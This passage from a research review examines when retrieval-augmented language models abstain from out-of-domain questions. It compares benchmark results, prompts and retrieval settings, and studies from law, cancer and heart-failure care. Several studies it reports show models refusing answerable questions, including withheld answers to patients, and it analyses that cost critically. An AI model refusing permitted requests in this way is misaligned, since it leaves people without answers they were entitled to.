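The researchers tested 27 models, 13 of them both with and without "thinking" (writing out reasoning before answering), for a total of 40 configurations. The table gives their average results.

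| | No retrieval | One round | Up to two further rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanswerable: abstains | 17.1% | 56.4% | 46.4% |
| Unanswerable: denies the premise | 32.4% | 13.8% | 17.5% |
| Unanswerable: gives an answer | 50.5% | 29.8% | 36.1% |
| Answerable: attempts an answer | 90.6% | 97.3% | 97.9% |
| Answerable: accuracy | 24.3% | 68.5% | 69.3% |

One round of retrieval more than tripled the abstention rate, and the increase was statistically significant in 38 of the 40 configurations. The average configuration still gave an unsupported reply to 43.6% of the unanswerable questions. A language model sorted the replies into the three kinds, and on a sample of 70 replies it matched the majority of three human annotators 96% of the time. Most disagreements were over replies that first abstained and then denied that the item exists.

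### More passages, fewer abstentions

Further searching can undo a correct abstention. When asked about the Sulfur Cube, a creature added after the cut-off, GPT-OSS 120B invented three types of it without any passages but abstained when given five. After further rounds of searching, it had retrieved a page on the Magma Cube, an older creature, and replied that the Magma Cube was "sometimes called a 'Sulfur Cube'" and came in three sizes.

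Further rounds of retrieval change several things. The model can end up with 15 passages instead of five, it writes new queries, and it judges in response to a separate prompt whether the passages are sufficient. To test the effect of the number of passages alone, Thakur and colleagues gave 11 models ten passages in a single round. The average abstention rate was 56.8% with five passages, 51.7% with ten, and 44.9% with further rounds. Having more passages therefore seems to explain part of the fall, but not necessarily all of it.

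The value of the further rounds depends on the share of out-of-domain queries. Suppose the gain in accuracy from 68.5% to 69.3% is real. If 2% of 10,000 queries are out of domain, the further rounds add about 78 correct answers and lose 20 abstentions. If 20% are out of domain, the rounds add 64 correct answers and lose 200 abstentions.

Better ranking had a similar but weaker effect. The researchers compared several retrieval methods on 12 models, with five passages each time. Their standard method combined keyword and dense search.

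| Retrieval method | Abstention, unanswerable | Accuracy, answerable |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword search only | 59.4% | 65.7% |
| Keyword and dense search | 54.7% | 70.1% |
| The same, with reworded queries and a reranker | 49.8% | 71.4% |

Adding both rewording and reranking lowered abstention for all 12 models, but few of the differences for individual models were statistically significant. Abstention may have fallen because better retrieval finds passages that look more like an answer. For the lithium question, a reranker would move the passage on blood thinners to the top, where the model is most likely to use it.

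### Thinking, size and release date

The averages hide large differences between models. This table gives abstention rates on the unanswerable questions. The last two columns cover the answerable questions after one round of retrieval.

| Model and release date | No retrieval | One round | Further rounds | Attempted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B (April 2026) | 6.0% | 83.3% | 76.0% | 95.7% | 69.5% |
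| Gemma 4 31B, thinking | 6.7% | 65.0% | 60.7% | 96.4% | 72.0% |
| Qwen3.5 27B (February 2026) | 2.3% | 36.0% | 19.7% | 99.0% | 77.2% |
| Qwen3.5 27B, thinking | 0.5% | 15.6% | 12.8% | 99.9% | 76.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash (December 2025) | 3.7% | 71.3% | 66.7% | 95.1% | 76.2% |
| Qwen3-Next 80B (September 2025) | 8.7% | 13.0% | 6.0% | 99.4% | 72.0% |
| GPT-5 mini (August 2025) | 43.0% | 70.3% | 52.7% | 97.6% | 73.9% |
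| Gemini 2.5 Flash, no thinking (June 2025) | 45.0% | 87.7% | 84.0% | 78.7% | 56.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B (December 2024) | 17.7% | 73.7% | 66.0% | 97.4% | 68.1% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash abstained most often after one round, but it also refused about a fifth of the answerable questions. When a player asked which creature would scare off a cave spider, it abstained although its top passage said that cave spiders "are scared of armadillos". Gemma 4 31B balanced abstaining and answering much better, but the test may be biased in its favor. Gemma also checked the questions, so an unanswerable question entered the test only if Gemma had already judged that the passages didn't answer it.

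Qwen3.5 27B had the highest accuracy of all 40 configurations but abstained on barely a third of the unanswerable questions. Finding answers is evidently a different skill from noticing that there is none. Among the 20 models with published weights, larger ones tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.60, where 1 would be a perfect match), but abstention had no significant association with size or release date.

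Without retrieval, thinking lowered the abstention rate by an average of 14 percentage points. It turned 372 abstentions into premise denials and did the reverse in only 51 cases. With one round of retrieval, thinking raised the abstention rate by an average of 11.6 points for the six Qwen3 models and lowered it by the same average amount for the other seven models.

Some of these findings depend on whether premise denials count as correct. After one round of retrieval, Cohere's Command A abstained on 69.7% of the unanswerable questions and the Qwen3.5 models on 35.1%. If denials also count as correct, the figures are 72.0% and 73.9%, and the difference disappears. Under that rule, without retrieval, thinking no longer lowers the rate, and newer models score better than older ones. Many newer models decline to answer by asserting that the item doesn't exist. For the vaccine assistant, the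 stricter count is right, because a denial would mislead anyone who asks about a newly approved vaccine.

### Does retrieval raise or lower abstention?

Joren and colleagues found that retrieval lowered abstention, but Thakur and colleagues found it raised abstention almost everywhere. The studies differ in several ways that could explain the disagreement.

Differences in the test questions explain much of the disagreement between studies. Joren and colleagues' questions all had answers, which retrieval often supplied. Abstention also fell with retrieval on the 700 answerable Minecraft questions, where the 40 configurations abstained 9.4% of the time without retrieval and 2.7% with one round. With retrieval, GPT-5 mini's abstention rate rose from 43.0% to 70.3% on the unanswerable questions but fell from 24.0% to 2.4% on the answerable ones, so a test using only answerable questions would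 have suggested that retrieval makes the model less likely to abstain.

This doesn't explain why the models in Joren and colleagues' study gave so many wrong answers when the passages were insufficient. Those models might have known part of the answer from training, since the questions covered subjects such as films and Wikipedia topics. A model with older training data knows much less about a Minecraft item from July 2025. Retrieval could therefore make models more likely to guess when they half-remember a fact, but less likely to guess when they don't know it at all.

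Thakur and colleagues asked the same 300 unanswerable questions with and without passages, and models abstained more often when they had passages, but the researchers also changed the prompt. Without passages, the model had to refuse if its own knowledge lacked the answer, beginning with "I do not know the answer". With passages, it had to refuse if "the provided context or your own knowledge does not contain the answer", beginning with "The provided context does not contain the answer".

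Read literally, the "or" requires the model to refuse when either source lacks the answer. The second refusal is also easier because the model only has to check the text, not its own memory. Some of the rise from 17.1% to 56.4% could therefore come from the wording. The researchers didn't test the two conditions with matching instructions.

Another of their experiments shows that a prompt can greatly affect how often a model abstains. They tested Abstain-R1, a model fine-tuned to refuse, with its own prompt template, and it abstained on 87.7% of the unanswerable questions. Its base model, Qwen2.5 3B, abstained on 35.7% with the standard prompt and 75.7% with Abstain-R1's template. The template therefore accounts for 40 points of the 52-point difference, and the training for the other 12.

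Results also depend on whether the prompt lets the model use parametric knowledge, which the standard Minecraft prompt does and the *RefusalBench* prompt doesn't. When Thakur and colleagues tried the restrictive prompt on nine configurations, with one passage per question, the models declined 93–99% of the unanswerable questions. They also declined 33–78% of the answerable ones, compared with 5–19% under the standard prompt. Only 46% of the answerable questions came with the passage they were based on, so many of these refusals followed the instruction correctly. An agency that wants every answer to come from its leaflets would want those refusals, but the operator of a general assistant would see them as failures.

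Peng and colleagues observed a similar tradeoff when they tried three prompts with GPT-4. The default prompt supplied the context and the question. A second prompt listed several kinds of request to refuse or question, and a third told the model to use only the context. They tested six kinds of unanswerable request, including out-of-domain queries. In the table, "handled" is the share of unanswerable requests, across all six kinds, that got an acceptable reply, and "correct" is the share of answerable questions that the system answered correctly.

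| Prompt | TriviaQA, handled | TriviaQA, correct | MuSiQue, handled | MuSiQue, correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 53.2% | 88.0% | 61.7% | 49.0% |
| List of requests to refuse or query | 84.3% | 88.4% | 85.8% | 44.0% |
| Only the context | 83.0% | 74.8% | 88.0% | 16.0% |

On MuSiQue, where a question needs facts from several passages, restricting the model to the context eliminated two-thirds of the correct answers. The list of bad requests achieved nearly as much and lost far fewer correct answers.

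Two other explanations for the disagreement are weaker. Counting premise denials as abstentions reduces the effect of retrieval in the Minecraft test but doesn't reverse it, and the abstention rate still rises significantly in 32 configurations. The age of the models doesn't explain the disagreement either. Llama 3.3 70B dates from 2024, like the models Joren and colleagues tested, and retrieval raised its abstention rate from 17.7% to 73.7%.

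Studies that report only accuracy can't settle the dispute. Li and colleagues found that GPT-3.5's accuracy on PubMedQA fell from 48.6% to 22.9% with an ill-matched corpus. This shows that the wrong passages can do considerable harm, but it doesn't show that the model abstained less. PubMedQA's answers are yes, no or maybe, so choosing at random would score about 33%. GPT-3.5 may have scored well below that because it often chose "maybe" when the passages didn't help, which the test would have marked as an error.

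### Rates from three benchmarks

Other tests give very different rates. Peng and colleagues tested 100 out-of-domain questions from recent news on each of two knowledge bases drawn from Wikipedia. They accepted a reply if the model refused to answer or pointed out that the data were insufficient. Miao and colleagues tested 227 cases in which company documents were related to the query but didn't contain enough evidence to answer it, and measured how often the model rejected the query. The Minecraft figures are for one round of retrieval, with thinking turned off in models that allow it.

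| Questions | Model (release) | Instruction on missing answers | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent news | GPT-4o (2024) | Not stated | 81–85% |
| Recent news | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) | Not stated | 95–97% |
| Recent news | Gemini Pro (2023) | Not stated | 77–79% |
| Company documents | Qwen3 30B Instruct (2025) | In about 70% of cases | 6.6% |
| Company documents | GPT-4.1 (2025) | In about 70% of cases | 10.1% |
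| Company documents | Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | In about 70% of cases | 33.6% |
| Company documents | Claude Opus 4.5 (2025) | In about 70% of cases | 42.7% |
| Minecraft additions | Qwen3.5 27B (2026) | Always | 36.0% |
| Minecraft additions | GPT-5 mini (2025) | Always | 70.3% |
| Minecraft additions | Gemini 3 Flash (2025) | Always | 71.3% |

The much worse results in the table since 2024 are more likely due to differences between the tests than to a decline in the models. A question drawn from the news may retrieve passages that obviously don't answer it, and Peng and colleagues rate out-of-domain questions as one of their two easiest kinds. Underspecified requests, such as "Is a pet allowed?", were much harder, and GPT-4o handled only 17% of them acceptably on TriviaQA.

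The company queries also come with an average of 8.4 instructions each, on matters such as format, intended reader and use of sources. Many ask for a summary or an analysis rather than a single fact, and related documents will often support part of the answer. Miao and colleagues call every reply that wasn't a rejection a hallucination, so Qwen3 30B's 6.6% rejection rate becomes a 93.4% hallucination rate. That is probably too harsh, because a reply that answers the supported part and admits the rest is missing would be better than a rejection. They also created 215 of the 227 cases artificially, and showed only for contradictions that artificial cases are about as hard as natural ones.

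Miao and colleagues' result on instructions is harder to dismiss. For only 2 of the 13 models did the rejection rate differ significantly between cases that told the model how to handle gaps and cases that didn't. In Mohammadi's pilot, a one-sentence instruction almost eliminated unsupported claims, possibly because it was the main instruction there, while in Miao and colleagues' study it was one of about eight. However, Miao and colleagues compared different queries with and without the instruction instead of assigning it at random, so the queries that had it may have been harder.

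Reasoning helped in the company test, where the thinking version of Qwen3 235B rejected 18.1 percentage points more of the cases than the standard version. This agrees with the Minecraft results for Qwen3 models, but the results for other models in the Minecraft test are a reason not to expect the same from every model.

None of these rates are for the largest models of 2026. To save money, Thakur and colleagues used small commercial models such as GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, and the newest model in the company test is Claude Opus 4.5. Abstention has no clear link to model size or release date, so the newest models may still have this problem, but they would need to be tested to find out.

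### When the answer key is wrong

To test abstention, researchers need to know which retrieved contexts contain the answer. Reading every context takes a lot of work, so they often rely on existing relevance labels. Annotators, or the software that built the test, have marked certain documents as "gold" for each question, and a context with no gold document counts as insufficient. But an unmarked document may also contain the answer.

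Kochergin and Konovalov give the example of a user who asks why glucose meters detect glucose but not other sugars. One retrieved document explains, in the same words as the gold document, that the meter uses an enzyme specific to glucose, but the labels mark this document as irrelevant. A model that answers correctly from it therefore loses credit for failing to abstain, while a model that refuses gains credit.

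They measured how common such errors are on 858 questions from conversations, using four retrievers of increasing quality. The language model phi-4 read each five-document context alongside the reference answer and judged whether the context contained the answer. Precision in the table is the share of "insufficient" labels that were correct, excluding contexts that contained only part of the answer.

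| Retriever | Contexts with no gold document | Of these, contain the answer | Precision of the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword search, latest question only | 72% | 28% | 0.68 |
| Keyword search with earlier conversation | 35% | 45% | 0.44 |
| Keyword search with model-written expansions | 23% | 68% | 0.18 |
| The same, plus dense retrieval | 18% | 72% | 0.10 |

The label becomes less accurate as the retriever improves, because a strong retriever finds more documents that contain the answer but aren't marked as gold, and leaves fewer contexts that really are insufficient. With the strongest retriever, about 158 contexts had no gold document. Roughly 114 of these contained the answer, 31 contained part of it and 13 contained none. A perfect system would answer the 114 correctly, but those answers would be scored as failures to abstain, giving it a 72% failure rate on contexts without a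 gold document.

Because phi-4 may label too many contexts as containing the answer, Kochergin and Konovalov had Claude Opus 5.5 check 250 contexts without seeing the labels or the retriever's name. By its judgements, precision fell from 0.70 to 0.21. They also had a small model, Qwen3 4B, answer the questions. When phi-4 had found the answer in a context with no gold document, Qwen3 4B answered correctly 62–67% of the time, compared with 23–30% when phi-4 had found no answer and 1% without any documents. The documents must therefore have supplied most of those correct answers. The judges often disagreed about individual contexts, so the exact size of the decline in precision is less certain than the decline itself.

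The labeling errors also change which methods look good. With the strongest retriever and the usual labels, three models' own estimates of whether a question was answerable had AUROCs of 0.50 to 0.54, which is close to guessing. With labels based on what the documents contained, Qwen3 4B reached 0.72. Under the usual labels, the best detector of insufficient context appeared to be a retrieval score that doesn't involve reading the documents.

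Unmarked copies of relevant documents could affect the comparison between gates and models that read the passages. Holdcroft and colleagues tested how well retrieval scores predict failure, which they defined as the absence of any relevant document. One of their benchmarks was BRIGHT, and Kochergin and Konovalov cite work showing that its collections contain unmarked copies of gold documents. In some of the failures that the scores didn't predict, the system may have retrieved one of these copies.

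The problem is smaller, but still present, when people do the labelling. On *MTRAG*, whose annotators judged the passages themselves, the precision of the label fell from 0.72 to 0.50 with better retrieval. The organisers of a later competition based on that benchmark noted that 27 systems had retrieved relevant passages for one question labelled "unanswerable".

The Minecraft test is less exposed to this problem because its unanswerable questions concern facts that nobody had documented at the cut-off date, but its answerable questions have a milder version of it. For 9% of them, the standard retriever didn't return the passage the question was based on. If no other retrieved passage contained the answer, a model that abstained was right that its passages didn't contain it, but the test counted a false refusal.

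## What unsupported answers cost in high-stakes settings

Suppose the vaccine assistant tells a user that lithium does not affect the vaccine. No leaflet mentions lithium, but the answer is true. Supporters of gates would call this a failure, because the agency has given advice that its documents don't contain. People who want the system to use the model's own knowledge would call it a success, at least if the answer was labeled. People who let a model read the passages and decide would judge the answer by whether the model's instructions allowed it to go beyond the passages.

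The best argument for calling a true but unsupported answer a failure is that the user can't tell it from a false one. If the model is right about such questions 90% of the time, one user in ten gets false advice in the same confident wording. The agency also can't correct these errors the way it would correct a leaflet, because they aren't in any document. The argument against calling it a failure is that a refusal would have withheld a true answer from someone who needed it. Both arguments concern many queries, so their strength depends on how often unsupported answers are false, how much harm the false ones do, and how much harm refusals do.

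### What the human ratings show

Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues had people rate 300 replies about COVID-19, half of them to out-of-domain queries. They also had people rate replies to 75 supported and 75 out-of-domain queries about substance use on the same five-point scale. GPT-4o wrote the COVID-19 replies, and GPT-3.5 wrote the substance-use replies.

| Average rating | Supported | Out-of-domain | p-value |
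|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19, relevance | 4.71 | 4.37 | 0.00004 |
| COVID-19, correctness | 4.43 | 4.38 | 0.571 |
| Substance use, relevance | 3.03 | 2.31 | 0.001 |
| Substance use, correctness | 4.33 | 4.09 | 0.064 |

Relevance fell significantly on both subjects, but correctness did not fall significantly on either. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues conclude that RAG systems often remain factually correct on out-of-domain queries. This is reassuring if only false answers count as failures.

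But a non-significant difference means only that chance could explain it. Based on the published averages and spreads, the true difference in correctness for COVID-19 could be anywhere from about 0.1 points in favour of the out-of-domain replies to 0.2 points against them. For substance use, which had half as many queries, the out-of-domain replies could still be half a point worse. To show that the replies were equally safe, the researchers would have had to set the largest acceptable fall in advance and collect enough ratings to rule out a bigger one.

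Some of their other results do show a fall. When they used GPT-4o to write the substance-use replies and a language model to judge them, correctness dropped significantly, from 4.84 to 4.41. The same kind of judge gave the COVID-19 replies 4.75 and 4.47, also a significant difference. That difference disappeared (4.76 and 4.78) when the researchers left out 18 replies that they thought nobody could assess scientifically. Leaving out those replies hardly changed the human ratings.

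An average score can also hide rare, dangerous answers. If three of the 150 out-of-domain replies had been dangerous and had scored 1 instead of 5, the average would have dropped by 0.08, too little for this comparison to detect. Even if none of the 150 had been dangerous, the true rate could be as high as 2% of out-of-domain queries. Across both groups of COVID-19 queries, 7% of the human correctness ratings were 1 or 2, but the published breakdown doesn't separate supported queries from unsupported ones.

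Scoring correctness apart from relevance is also a problem. The language-model judge scored correctness from the reply alone, without seeing the question. "The vaccine is safe for most adults" would score well, but a patient who had asked about lithium would probably read it as a yes. The fall in relevance scores may therefore reflect some of the danger.

The ratings also apply to an unusual assistant, because the researchers gave the generator a persona that never refuses in order to get as many replies as possible. It answered 281 of the 300 COVID-19 queries. For the rest, they used a second prompt that told the model to make an educated guess if the context lacked the answer, and got 16 more. Considerable disagreement among the raters also makes a real difference harder to find. Four of the ten agreed so little with the others on correctness that the researchers dropped their scores.

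### Cancer questions outside the official source

Nishisako, Higashi and Wakao (2025), in *Reducing Hallucinations and Trade-Offs in Responses in Generative AI Chatbots*, compared a closed knowledge base with the open web. They built six chatbots that answered questions in Japanese. Two used the website of the National Cancer Center's information service, which medical professionals write and review. Two used the top Google results, and two had no source. In each pair, one chatbot ran on GPT-4 and the other on GPT-3.5.

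The researchers asked 62 questions. The official website covered 31 of them. The other 31 came from common concerns on a public question forum, and the researchers checked that the website didn't cover them. They instructed each model to say so if it didn't know the answer. All the figures in the table are out of 31.

| Chatbot | Covered: answered | Covered: hallucinated | Not covered: answered | Not covered: hallucinated |
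|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official website, GPT-4 | 22 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Official website, GPT-3.5 | 30 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Google, GPT-4 | 14 | 2 | 16 | 6 |
| Google, GPT-3.5 | 28 | 3 | 22 | 11 |
| No source, GPT-4 | 31 | 12 | 31 | 11 |
| No source, GPT-3.5 | 31 | 15 | 31 | 10 |

The chatbots limited to the official website declined every question the site didn't cover, but with only 31 questions, the true failure rate could still be around 10%.

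Web search made little difference to the quality of the answers. When the Google-backed chatbots answered a question that the official site didn't cover, 38% of GPT-4's answers and 50% of GPT-3.5's contained a hallucination. With no source, GPT-4 hallucinated on 35% of the same questions and GPT-3.5 on 32%. The Google-backed chatbots avoided some bad answers to these questions, but only by declining to answer.

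It isn't clear how many of those errors came from missing support, because Nishisako and colleagues didn't check whether the web pages were accurate. A chatbot may have faithfully repeated a page that promotes an unproven treatment. Choosing better pages would prevent that kind of error, but having the chatbot abstain when the passages lack an answer would not.

Their definition of a hallucination also includes unsupported answers that might turn out to be true. In a breakdown of 76 hallucinations (their tables add up to 72), 51 were clearly false and 25 were confident claims without medical evidence, such as one chatbot's claim that turkey tail is the mushroom known to be effective against cancer. This strict rule seems right for cancer treatment, because a patient who gives up a proven therapy for an unproven one takes the risk whether or not the claim is later confirmed.

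### Legal research: missing sources and misread ones

The distinction is more concrete in law, because a lawyer usually needs to cite an authority as well as say something true. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) tested three commercial research tools on 202 legal queries and graded the replies by hand. They registered the queries in advance so that nobody could pick ones that made a product look bad.

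They count a reply as hallucinated if it contains a false statement or cites a source that doesn't support what it claims. A true statement with an irrelevant citation is therefore a hallucination, while one with no citation counts as incomplete, like a refusal. Under this scheme, the fault is claiming support that doesn't exist, which is a sensible middle position between the two sides of the dispute.

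| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% |

Ask Practical Law AI comes closest to an assistant that receives many out-of-domain queries. It searches only articles by the publisher's own lawyers, not cases and statutes, and Magesh and colleagues attribute its many incomplete replies to this. Although it abstained often, nearly half of the replies that were not incomplete were hallucinated.

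The other two tools search collections that in principle contain everything needed to answer the queries, so gaps in the knowledge base can't explain most of their errors. Magesh and colleagues print ten examples of hallucinations from Westlaw, and nine of them misreport a real case. In one, Westlaw's answer was that the Supreme Court had treated collateral as a return of part of the loan money in *Robers v. United States*, when the Court had held the opposite. Another answer attributed to the court a promise that the defendant had made. In both cases the source was there and the model misread it, so testing whether the passages contained the answer would not have stopped either reply.

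In a trial run not counted in the rates above, Lexis+ AI made a different error. Asked about abortion law, it applied a standard that the Supreme Court had overruled, and cited a valid later case that only describes that standard. Like the booster leaflet, the standard was out of date, and the remedy is to track which rulings still stand.

Only some of the examples show an answer with no support at all. In the clearest one, Lexis+ AI, a product that lawyers pay for, was asked for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who never existed. It offered *Luther v. Locke*, a real but obscure case by another judge. Magesh and colleagues think the retriever picked the case because the plaintiff's surname matches the judge's first name and the opinion often uses the word "judge". The generator then presented the case as Wilgarten's work.

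The range of 17% to 33% covers misreading and outdated law as well as missing support, probably in different proportions for each tool, so it does not measure how often the tools give unsupported answers to out-of-domain queries. The figures also date from spring 2024, and LexisNexis had already released a second version of its product when the paper appeared.

In the best-known legal incident, a New York lawyer faced sanctions in 2023 for filing a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. The incident shows how a false citation can harm the person who relies on it, but the published account doesn't involve a retrieval system, so it isn't evidence about what happens when a knowledge base can't support an answer.

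### A real citation for the wrong claim

An invented case is fairly easy to catch, because a lawyer who looks it up finds nothing. A real case that doesn't support the claim passes that check. To find the error, the lawyer has to read the case, judge its authority and compare it with the sentence in the reply. Magesh and colleagues argue that this may make such errors more dangerous than invented cases.

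The abortion example shows how the surrounding software can add to the problem. Lexis+ AI displayed a symbol next to the cited case indicating that the case is still good law. The symbol was accurate for that case, but the claim rested on the overruled case described inside it. A reader could easily take the symbol as a sign that the answer was also correct.

The same thing could happen with the lithium question. If the assistant answers that there is no interaction and links to the leaflet on blood thinners, the patient sees a genuine, current page on medicines and vaccines under the agency's official logo, and may never notice that it doesn't mention lithium. Dense retrieval makes this likely because it selects passages by their similarity to the question.

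A missing citation can also mislead. Magesh and colleagues saw Westlaw state propositions from overruled cases without citing those cases. They suspect that the software writes the text first and then suppresses citations to cases that carry a warning flag. If so, a filter meant to keep out bad law leaves the claim in place but removes the citation and its warning, which would have been the user's quickest way to discover the error.

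Longer answers also take more work to check, because they contain more claims that could be wrong and more citations to open. Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words, compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI and 175 for Ask Practical Law AI.

Magesh and colleagues' argument that citations raise trust is plausible, but they graded replies without testing how lawyers respond to them. An experiment could show people the same unsupported answer with no citation, with a link to a related page, and with a link to an unrelated one. If more people believe the answer with the related link, and few of them open the link, the argument holds.

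### When the system refuses

A refusal may leave the person who asked worse off, even if it looks safe in a log because the assistant said nothing false. GPT-4 with the official website, the cancer chatbot that never hallucinated, declined 9 of the 31 questions that the website answers. GPT-3.5 with the same website declined only one but produced two hallucinations.

Zhang, Phan and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medical Question Answering on a Heart Failure Dataset*, looked at refusals by level of risk. They sorted 109 questions about heart failure into three groups:

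- **Answerable** (66 questions): factual questions, such as which tests doctors use for diagnosis. The system answers with quotations from a patient-education website.
- **Helpful deferral** (17): questions about managing one's own health. The system gives the same kind of answer but starts with advice to consult a professional.
- **Nonanswerable** (26): questions that the website doesn't cover, or that call for urgent care, a diagnosis or a specific treatment. The system declines and refers the user to a professional.

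The last group combines lack of support with lack of permission, so the results can't show how well the system handles either one.

GPT-3.5 screened the questions by classifying each one before retrieval. It caught all 26 nonanswerable questions but also refused 12 of the other 83, including one about how to respond to dizzy spells while on ACE inhibitors or ARBs, which are common heart medicines. The website has an answer to that question, and a dizzy patient may need it soon.

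Zhang and colleagues regard it as a strength that 27 of the classifier's 29 errors were on the cautious side. That is fair for 15 of them, which only added an unnecessary warning at the top of an answer, but the other 12 withheld the answer altogether. The difference matters because the researchers want to offer the assistant to patients after hours, when their nurses aren't available and being told to consult a professional is of little help.

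The perfect score on nonanswerable questions also needs some caution, because with 26 questions the true miss rate could be as high as 11%. GPT-3.5 drafted the labels that the researchers then reviewed, so the test may favour GPT-3.5. The researchers measured how closely the answers matched the website's text and didn't test the system with patients.

In an emergency, a refusal can do more harm than most wrong answers. Suppose someone asks a substance-use assistant for help because a friend has taken an unfamiliar drug and won't wake up. If the knowledge base has no page on that drug, the query is out of domain, and a system that simply abstains would reply that it has no information. But the friend needs an ambulance whatever the drug is. Such a system should check separately for signs of an emergency and give the emergency number first, without requiring a supporting passage.

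Even in less urgent cases, the wording of a refusal affects how much harm it does. Asked to recommend a hospital in a district of Sapporo for a friend with bile duct cancer, one cancer chatbot replied only that its text had no such information. Another gave the same answer but added that a cancer consultation centre could help find a hospital with the right experience. The chatbots without sources listed hospitals, including one that doesn't exist. The reply that mentioned the centre was the best of these, but only 18 of the 116 refusals in Nishisako and colleagues' study included a suggestion like it.

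### Choosing a threshold by cost

None of these studies followed a reply through to a harmed patient or a lost case, so anyone who sets a threshold has to assume some costs. Let a right answer cost nothing, a wrong answer cost $W$ and a refusal cost $A$. If the answer has a probability $p$ of being right, answering costs $(1-p)W$ on average. Answering is then cheaper than refusing when

$$p > 1 - \frac{A}{W}$$

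The costs in this table are invented.

| Setting | Wrong answer, $W$ | Refusal, $A$ | Answer if $p$ is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film guide | 2 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Vaccine assistant, pharmacist available by phone | 100 | 2 | 0.98 |
| Midwives' assistant, no specialist to call | 100 | 30 | 0.70 |

In both medical settings, a wrong answer does equal harm, and giving an answer that is 90% likely to be right carries an expected harm of 10 units. The vaccine assistant should refuse, because a refusal does only 2 units of harm when a pharmacist can take the question, but the midwives' assistant should answer, because a refusal there does 30. High stakes alone therefore don't justify a high confidence threshold for answering. The right threshold depends just as much on what the user can do after a refusal, which is also why handing the question to a person is so valuable where someone is available.

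The dispute over true but unsupported answers fits into the same calculation. Someone who objects to them can add a cost $U$ to every unsupported answer, true or false, for advice that nobody can check or correct. The threshold becomes

$$p > 1 - \frac{A-U}{W}$$

With $U = 2$, the vaccine assistant should never give an unsupported answer, since even one certain to be true would be as bad as a refusal. For the midwives' assistant, the threshold rises only from 0.70 to 0.72. So people can disagree about the principle and still agree on what to do where refusals are very harmful. In legal research, an unsourced answer may save little work for a lawyer who has to find an authority anyway, so $U$ is close to $A$ and the strict rule makes sense.

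Rare disasters can dominate $W$. Suppose 99 of every 100 wrong answers from the vaccine assistant cause 5 units of harm each and the hundredth causes 9,500. The average is about 100, and nearly all of it comes from one answer. A team that reviewed a few dozen errors would probably see only the mild ones and set $W$ at 5, which would make its threshold 0.60 instead of 0.98.

The cancer results give a rough estimate of $p$ for one real case. GPT-4 with Google answered 16 questions that the official site didn't cover, and 10 of the answers had no hallucination, although some of these may have been vague. That makes $p$ about 0.63, below the threshold for either medical setting in the table. At that level, answering is better than refusing only if a hallucination does less than about 2.7 times as much harm as a refusal. A hospital would struggle to defend that assumption for a question about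 which mushroom treats cancer.
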